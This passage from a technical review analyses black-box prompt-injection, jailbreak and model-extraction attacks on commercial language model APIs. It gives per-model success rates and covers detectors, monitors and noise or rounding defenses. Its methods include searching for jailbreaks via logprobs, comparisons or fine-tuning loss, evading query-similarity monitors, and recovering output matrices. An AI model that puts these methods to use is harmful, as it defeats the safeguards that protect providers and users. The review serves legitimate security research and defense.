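The text experiments covered prompt injection and jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues adapted 56 injection cases from AgentDojo, a test environment in which models use tools such as email while reading documents that may contain hostile instructions. An injection succeeded if the model carried out the planted action. For jailbreaks, they used 50 requests from AdvBench, allowed 200 queries per request, and had other language models judge the replies. The table shows success rates in percent, with a dash where the API returned no logprobs.

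| Attack | Model | Before search | With logprobs | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
| Injection | GPT-4o mini | 32.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Injection | GPT-4o | 23.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| Injection | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6 | – | 55.4 |
| Injection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8 | – | 62.5 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
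| Jailbreak | GPT-4 Turbo | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4.1 mini | 28 | 56 | 98 |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | – | 40 |

On GPT-4o, the difference between 76.8% and 75.0% is one case, 43 successes against 42. The results for GPT-4o mini also differ by one case, in the other direction. With 56 cases, a success rate near 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for logprobs. The Llama row may mix two test sets, because its first two percentages match 24 and 35 successes out of 57 cases, while the third matches 42 out of 56.

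On GPT-4.1 mini, the comparison search succeeded on 49 requests and the logprob search on 28, a gap that chance can't explain. But the logprob search tried to make an agreeable opening more likely, while the comparison search, on GPT and Claude models, tried to reduce signs of refusal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing for an agreeable opening may itself trigger a model's defenses. If so, the result shows that the logprob search had a poor target, and an attacker with logprobs could choose a better one.

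The comparison search on GPT-4.1 mini took only 4.9 queries on average, so it is unclear how much the comparisons contributed. If every attempt had a 28% chance of success, at least one of five unguided attempts would succeed 81% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would probably be lower. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that doesn't use the model's answers.

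They also give query counts only for their own method, so the table can't show whether logprobs shorten a search. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes this kind of comparison because a success rate doesn't show how many steps an attack used, which may be 500 rounds of optimization or a single rewrite.

The results on Claude show most directly that withholding logprobs doesn't prevent a search. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, a search that started from a handwritten prompt already known to be strong raised the success rate from 0% to 100% in an average of 12.5 queries. Starting from a random point, the search reached 78% in an average of 27.9 queries. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, with a success rate of 40% after an average of 79.3 queries. It is unknown how much better an attacker with logprobs would have done on either model.

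The jailbreak results exclude GPT-4o mini, on which the method failed. The model compared prompt injections but consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, so the search had no comparisons to use.

### Results on images

In the image tests, the attacker altered 57 photographs so that a model would deny seeing what they showed. Both searches appear to have altered the images in the same way, so these tests come closer to isolating the effect of access. Each pixel could change by up to an eighth of the full brightness range. Zhang and colleagues call these changes imperceptible, but the models' explanations sometimes mentioned colored shapes on the images.

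Each search was run both from the original photographs and from images already altered to fool open image-recognition models. The second approach is a transfer attack followed by a search. All figures in the table are percentage success rates for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success.

| Model | Comparisons | Logprobs | Transfer, then comparisons | Transfer, then logprobs |
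|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3 | 93.0 | 66.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0 | 96.5 | 71.9 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3 | 45.6 | 71.9 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1 | 10.5 | 70.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 87.7 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | – | 80.7 | – |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | – | 59.6 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | – | 56.1 | – |
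| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | – | 64.9 | – |

Losing access to logprobs lowered the success rate on GPT-4o mini from 87.7% to 50.8%, and the average across the six models that returned logprobs from 69% to 30%. Llama 3.2 90B is the exception, because the logprob search did unusually badly on that model.

An attacker can make up much of this loss by starting from transferred images. These alone fooled the same six models 71% of the time on average, slightly more often than the logprob search did from the original photographs. Adding comparisons raised the average to 75%, while adding logprobs instead raised it to 92%. Comparisons helped more on Claude Opus 4, where they raised the success rate from 31.6% to 64.9%.

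Logprobs mattered more when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. On the Qwen and Llama models, these targeted attacks succeeded only with logprobs. But the comparison search worked on some stronger models, and raised the success rate on GPT-5 mini from 70.1% to 79.0%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. The three Qwen models fit that pattern, with success rates rising from 5.3% to 47.4% as the models get larger. But GPT-5 mini resisted the image search better than GPT-4o mini did, Claude Opus 4 resisted it better than Claude Haiku 3.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Sonnet 3.5. A newer model may compare inputs more accurately and also have stronger safety training, and these tests can't separate the two effects.

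### Using the training loss

Labunets and colleagues found that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini models returned a score that attackers could use to search for prompts. The service let developers train models on their own examples and reported a training loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the desired answer. If the training barely changes the model, the reported loss is close to the original model's loss. An attacker can therefore submit candidate prompts with the output they want and use the losses to compare the prompts. Unlike top-k logprobs, the loss gives a score for any target text.

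Google didn't document the loss, but experiments suggested that it was roughly

loss ≈ K − log p(target)

where K depends on the prompt. An attacker compares different prompts, so K doesn't cancel and makes the score noisy. When Labunets and colleagues compared ten slightly different prompts, the one with the lowest loss was usually among the best few by logprob. The service also returned the losses in shuffled order. The researchers worked out the order with about 7–8% of positions wrong, which was accurate enough for the search.

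The attack was tested on 40 prompt injections from Meta's PurpleLlama benchmark. The control was the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Original injection | Search with random scores | Search with training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5 | 43.8 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 |

Labunets and colleagues print 63.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in one place, probably by swapping two digits. For each injection, they counted the best result from 45 rounds, which gives both the loss-guided search and the random search an advantage over the original injection. The difference between the last two columns is therefore the better measure of what the loss contributed, and it is about 21 points on both models. Random changes over many attempts added 16 to 19 points by themselves.

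The loss helped less when the attacker reused the injections on another model. Injections developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash and guided by the loss succeeded 89.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for those from the random search.

The attack was cheap but slow. Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, each scoring 1,000 candidates, for a total of 90,000 scores. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, so the researchers paid only to test the resulting prompts, which cost less than $10 in total. One injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Running all 40 injections one after another on Gemini 1.5 Flash would take 100 days.

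Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024, and Google restricted the service in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate, so that training now changes the model noticeably, and required batches of at least four examples, so that an attacker can no longer match a loss to a single prompt. OpenAI began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers had reported the attack to it. Such limits also constrain honest developers, who sometimes need small learning rates for stable training.

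### Tests published in 2026

Text-only attacks can outperform attacks that use a model's weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared the gradient-based GCG with the text-only TAP. On 80 AgentDojo cases with the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP reached 45.2% and GCG 24.1%.

When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided choices with random ones, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for the original on the same tasks. This shows that gradients added little. Both versions still used the model's probabilities to pick the best candidate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probabilities added.

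TAP relies on a capable attacking model instead of logprobs. An injection that had to work across many tasks succeeded against Qwen3-4B 45.2% of the time when GPT-5 wrote it and 10.7% when GPT-5 mini did. An attacker without logprobs may therefore have to spend more on the attacking model.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack than Qwen3-4B. TAP's average success rate was 4.7%, although at least one of four separate searches succeeded in 30% of the cases. Injections developed with GCG on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time.

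An attacker can also take probabilities from a different model. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small model to write injections and had GPT-4o mini compare each new injection with the best so far. They used GPT-4o mini's logprobs to turn its answer into a continuous score. The target's provider can't prevent this by withholding the target's logprobs or training it to refuse comparisons.

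Chen and colleagues also tested their attack without this score. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the success rate on GPT-5 nano fell from 36.57% to 25.00%, while on GPT-4.1 nano it fell only from 97.69% to 95.14%. The score therefore helped more on the model where the attack succeeded less often. The attacker must be able to see whether the planted action happened and, in the main tests, must also know whether the user's own task succeeded. These conditions are realistic in a test environment but less so in an attack on a stranger's email assistant.

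On the full set of AgentDojo tasks, the attack succeeded in 58.00% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.49% on GPT-5 nano. The best handwritten injections reached 23.60% and 1.60%.

Other studies disagree about whether text feedback helps. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model was told after each attempt whether it had evaded a monitor and jailbroken the target. It did worse than one that only repeated the first step.

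*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) found that a numerical score makes later attempts more useful. It ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B for 15 rounds each. The attack that used only the model's replies had 11% of its successes after the third round, compared with 37% for the attack guided by the model's loss. The reply-only attack tended to drift from the original request to avoid refusals.

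The commercial models targeted in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well text-only search works on GPT-6 or other models released in late 2026.

### Detecting and disrupting a search

Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could look for long runs of similar queries. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built such a detector for attempts to extract hidden prompts. It first screens each query separately, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the same session. A classifier examines the pattern of links in unusually large clusters, and the system blocks the session if the pattern looks like an attack.

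In tests with one attack query for every nine ordinary ones, the detector caught between 91.14% and 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. When Nayan and colleagues placed it in front of small open models, two attacks that adapted to the replies recovered the exact hidden prompt in at most 1% of cases.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary traffic. If one query in 1,000 were part of an attack, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for every attack query. Most of the measured rates were below 1%, but even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms per attack query.

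The detector may also be too slow for short searches. It analyzes a cluster only after 30 related queries, while the comparison-based jailbreaks took about 15 queries or fewer on four of the six models. Only the step that screens individual queries could stop those searches, and Nayan and colleagues trained that step to recognize prompt extraction, not jailbreaks. Their threat model also excludes attackers who spread queries over several accounts.

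Longer searches are more exposed to account bans. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) spent $330 on 660,000 queries against Anthropic's safety classifiers and $210 on 800,000 against OpenAI's, getting one bit of feedback per query. Their accounts were exempt from the bans that so many flagged requests would normally bring.

A provider can also detect attacks using probabilities that it doesn't return to customers. Detectors that rely only on the similarity of queries need a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so attackers can evade them by making their queries less alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) combines query similarity with changes in a classifier's output probabilities from one query to the next. This method detected all attack sequences, compared with 97% for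 earlier detectors, and reduced false positives from 42% to 6%. The study didn't test language models.

Monitoring the harmfulness of a conversation works less well. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that added up harmfulness scores across turns missed 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, because the attacks split harmful requests into parts that looked harmless. It flagged 12% of the jailbroken conversations and 15% of the others.

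*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes answering suspected jailbreaks with harmless text that looks like a successful result, so that an automated attacker stops searching. The defense depends on fooling the attacker's judge, so it would be less useful against prompt injection, where an attacker who wanted the model to send an email can check whether the email arrived.

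## Noise, rounding and changes to the output layer

A provider can keep logprobs and logit bias but make the returned numbers less exact by adding random noise or rounding. This makes the output matrix harder to steal but is less effective against a search for jailbreaks. Redesigning the output layer can completely prevent lists of logits from revealing the hidden dimension, but it has major drawbacks.

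### Fresh noise and fixed noise

If the provider adds a new random error to every value it returns, an attacker can send the same request many times and average the readings. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so 100 repeats reduce a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.05. They also multiply the cost by 100. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the output matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost $2,000 without noise, so 100 repeats would raise that to $200,000.

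The provider can prevent this averaging by using the same noise every time a prompt is repeated, so the attacker learns nothing new from the repeats. The provider can compute the noise from the prompt and a secret key, so it doesn't have to store past prompts.

Either kind of noise has to affect the model's choice of token as well as the reported logprobs. Otherwise an attacker can ignore the logprobs and find the logits by searching with bias alone. This takes about 15 times as many queries as reading five exact logprobs, far fewer than 100 repeats would take. But noise in the logits also changes the text that honest customers get. In the three-token example, A's logit is 3 above B's. If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit, B overtakes A about 1.7% of the time.

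### Extracting the matrix from noisy logits

Carlini and colleagues tested fixed noise on GPT-2 and on OpenAI's ada and babbage. They added random errors to logits they had already recovered, extracted the output matrix again and measured its error. For GPT-2 they compared the result with the true matrix, and for the OpenAI models with the matrix they had extracted without noise. They say enough noise would prevent the attack but don't recommend a level. They present the experiment as measuring a trade-off between security and usefulness, but it measured only the extraction error, not how much the noise degraded the models.

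This experiment didn't address attacks that combine many prompts. An attacker can't remove fixed noise by averaging repeated readings of one prompt, but can collect more prompts. In the earlier four-token model, C's logit is the sum of A's and B's for every prompt, while the errors differ from prompt to prompt. With thousands of prompts, an attacker can estimate such relations despite the errors, much like fitting a line through scattered points. If the errors are independent between prompts and equally strong for every token, the estimate keeps improving as the attacker adds prompts. Fixed noise therefore protects the logits of a single prompt much better than it protects the output matrix, which all prompts share.

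### Why quantized weights don't help

Many providers quantize their models, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory and time. This changes the logits, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether it hindered their attack. They recovered the same hidden dimension from LLaMA 7B, with the same number of queries, at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

They attribute this to the small size of the changes, but the structure of the changes probably matters more. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format moved the logits by up to about one unit. Independent noise of that size would blur the singular values considerably, but quantization changes the weights only once, and the model then uses the same rounded output matrix for every prompt. That matrix still has only 4,096 columns, so the logits still span at most 4,096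 dimensions. Rounding in the earlier layers changes the hidden vector but not its number of dimensions. Only errors that arise after the model multiplies the hidden vector by the output matrix can add dimensions.

Such errors blurred the drop in the singular values in the NightVision tests, but the curve still contained information about the dimension.

### Prompt search with noisy scores

A search for jailbreaks needs much less precision, because the attacker only has to know which of two candidate prompts scores higher. If each score includes fresh, normally distributed noise, the chance of ranking them correctly depends on the gap between the true scores.

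| Standard deviation of the noise | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.068 | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 53% | 76% | 98% |
| 3 | 51% | 59% | 76% |

The first row uses the fluctuation that Hayase and colleagues measured in OpenAI's API. With noise of 1, six readings of each candidate are enough to rank two candidates that differ by 1 correctly 95% of the time, but a difference of 0.1 requires about 540 readings of each. Noise therefore mainly hides small improvements, and a search that raises a target token's logprob from −12 to nearly 0 can still find the large ones.

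None of the search studies described earlier added noise on purpose, so the evidence is indirect. The random search on GPT-4 Turbo and the fine-tuning attack on Gemini both worked despite noisy scores.

Fixed noise gives every candidate prompt its own permanent error, which the attacker can't average away. If the noise affects only the reported logprobs, the search will sometimes keep a prompt just because its error made the target token look more likely. If the noise affects the logits from which the model picks its tokens, it doesn't mislead the search, because a favorable error makes the target token more likely every time the attacker sends that prompt.

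### What the digits of a logprob reveal

Rounding would also hide what unrounded logprobs can reveal about how a provider runs its model. Models store numbers in formats of different precision. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits and divide them differently between range and precision. For values between 16 and 32, neighboring numbers are 0.125 apart in BF16, 0.0156 apart in FP16 and about 0.000002 apart in FP32.

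The API usually calculates logprobs in FP32, subtracting the same quantity from every logit. In the three-token example, the logits 4, 1 and −2 become logprobs of −0.051, −3.051 and −6.051. Adding 0.051 to each makes all three whole numbers again. Three values might do this by coincidence, but 20 almost certainly would not.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used this to identify the number format from a single API call. To test for BF16, they try each of the format's 65,536 values as the first token's logit. Each guess implies a shift, and they check whether that shift also puts the other 19 tokens' logits on BF16 values. They test the coarsest formats first and conclude that the logits are in FP32 if nothing else fits.

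They found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The BF16 results are stronger because they are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method returns FP32 by default, so it would also return FP32 if a provider stored logits in BF16 but adjusted them in FP32 before the softmax. It also doesn't reveal the format of the model's other layers.

The shift also does not always reveal the constant that the softmax hides. In the example, adding 0.051 gives 0, −3 and −6, while adding 4.051 gives the true logits, 4, 1 and −2, and both sets are whole numbers.

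To hide the format by rounding, the provider has to round to steps at least as wide as the gaps between the format's values. These gaps grow with the size of the logits.

| Size of the logits | Gap between BF16 values | Decimals the provider can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0 |

In early 2024, gpt-3.5-turbo returned logprobs such as −2.8361456, with seven decimals. A provider using BF16 would have to drop between five and seven of them. Rounding to one decimal changes a probability by at most about 5% of its value, which most customers could accept. Rounding to whole numbers would turn a logprob of −0.22 for "Yes" into 0, making a probability of 80% look like 100%.

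Fixed noise would hide the format with less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, about half the widest gap in the table, would blur that gap and typically change a probability by 6%. Much smaller noise would defeat the published test, which accepts only tiny deviations, but an attacker could loosen the test. An attacker gains little from knowing the format. Customers may gain more, since they could notice when a provider switches to a cheaper one.

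### Attackers who expect rounding

A defense that stops a published attack may fail against one designed to get around it. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja demonstrated this in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, using very small networks with one numerical output. The published attack recovers a network's weights by changing the input slightly and measuring tiny changes in the output. Rounding the output to steps of about 0.0000000005 stopped that attack in all nine trials.

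They then wrote an attack that takes larger steps through the input and counts how many rounding levels the output crosses. On networks with one hidden layer, it succeeded in five of six trials with rounding steps of about 0.000008, 16,000 times as wide as those that stopped the original attack. With rounding steps of 0.00003, it succeeded in one of six. Even that coarser rounding changed the outputs by only about five parts in a million, so it seems possible to defend these networks effectively while barely changing their outputs. But in a preliminary result on a deeper network, the new attack worked even with rounding steps of 0.008.

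Language model APIs accept tokens, so an attacker can't change the input by tiny amounts, but can adjust the logit bias instead if the returned logprobs reflect it. The attacker raises the bias gradually and notes where the rounded logprob jumps to the next value. With logprobs rounded to two decimals, locating a jump to within one millionth takes about 14 queries. The search that doesn't use logprobs needs 3.7 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision, so rounding can't force an attacker to make more queries than that.

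A provider can block both methods by rounding the logits before it adds the bias. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a form of this rounding, intended to make a model choose the same tokens at different numerical precisions. The system divides each logit by a chosen width, rounds the result to a whole number and picks the token with the highest value, or the one with the lower ID if two are tied. This takes almost no computing time but discards real differences between logits. With a width of 0.5, logits of 4.1 and 3.9 both become 8, so the model may pick the less likely token.

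Rounding can also leak information. Chen and Gong used it to recover the constant shared by all logits. As a defense, they propose subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. The pairs 30 and 28, and 29.875 and 27.875, then both become 0 and −2, so an attacker can't distinguish them with any choice of bias. In their tests, this removed every observed difference between such pairs and left the model's token choices unchanged. The defense requires one subtraction per token, but it protects only the constant, so an attacker can still recover the differences between logits.

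### A nonlinear output layer

The attack on the output matrix works because the model computes all its logits in one linear step from a hidden vector shorter than the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting this step in two, with a nonlinear function in between. The first part would expand the hidden vector to more than the vocabulary size, and the second would turn the result into logits. The logits could then vary in as many independent directions as there are tokens, so their singular values would not drop at the hidden dimension.

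The second matrix would make the output layer much larger. With 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000, an ordinary output matrix has about 410 million weights, while the two new matrices would have at least 10.4 billion. The provider would have to train both matrices, and the model would have to use them for every token it generates.

A narrower middle layer would add fewer weights. Expanding the hidden vector to 8,192 numbers would only double the size of the output layer. But the final step would then be a linear map from those 8,192 numbers, so the attacker would measure 8,192 instead of the model's true width and could still recover the last matrix.

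A more flexible output layer may not improve the model enough to justify the expense. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. If those are the tokens that matter, secrecy would be the provider's main reason to use a more flexible layer.

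Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs without a low-rank output, such as models that read and write bytes instead of tokens. A byte has 256 possible values, so a list of 256 logits can't reveal a hidden dimension in the thousands. They consider this defense complete but the most expensive, because the provider has to train a new model. However, it protects only the output matrix. If the API returns five logprobs that reflect logit bias, an attacker could still read the whole list for a prompt, and would need only 64 queries, compared with 25,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000.

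### Adding false dimensions

Carlini and colleagues also describe a change that needs no retraining. The provider adds extra columns to the output matrix, perpendicular to the existing ones, and appends random numbers to the hidden vector each time the model runs. The extra columns are weak enough to barely affect the predictions but strong enough to look real. In their demonstration, 256 extra columns made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, and made the output matrix a third larger.

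The trick can only make a model look wider, so the attacker still learns an upper limit on its width. If the provider draws new random numbers for each request, they average to zero, and an attacker can remove the false dimensions by averaging repeated readings. An API that returned complete lists would reveal the false dimensions even faster, because the attacker could subtract two replies to the same prompt, which cancels the real dimensions and leaves only the false ones.

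Fixing the random numbers for each prompt prevents both tests, but the attacker still recovers a space that contains the real output matrix's columns along with the false ones. The defense hides the model's width better than it hides the weights, and it does not hinder a search for jailbreaks.

### Deliberate noise and ordinary variation

No provider is publicly known to add noise to its logits or logprobs on purpose. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions Carlini and colleagues found for five of its models were exactly right, so those models had no false dimensions in early 2024.

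In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user suspected that newer models returned logprobs in "an obfuscated format" with added jitter. The user's example has a simpler explanation. The most likely token had a logprob of about −0.0000011, and others had −13.75000095, −17.50000191 and −19.75000191. These values would result if the logits were exactly 13.75, 17.5 and 19.75 below the top one. The softmax subtracts the same 0.0000011 from each, and FP32 rounds each result to the nearest value it can store. Independent noise on each logprob would have scattered the values.

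The BF16 pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is also evidence against added noise, but it can't rule out noise that OpenAI added before converting the logits to BF16. The test can't show whether Gemini 2.0's logits contain noise, because finely graded noise would produce the same FP32 result as no noise. It is also unclear whether the defenses that Google adopted in 2024 included noise.

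Ordinary variation between calls is well documented and can be large. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the number of requests processed together, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can change a model's replies. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compared two standard ways of computing attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. In 32-bit precision (FP32), every logit agreed to within 0.0001. In the 16-bit format BF16, the largest difference averaged 2.08, and the most likely token changed for 8% of prompts.

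This variation gives providers little protection, because an attacker can average it out like fresh noise. In laboratory tests by Chauvin and colleagues, averaging only ten readings was enough to detect small changes to a model.
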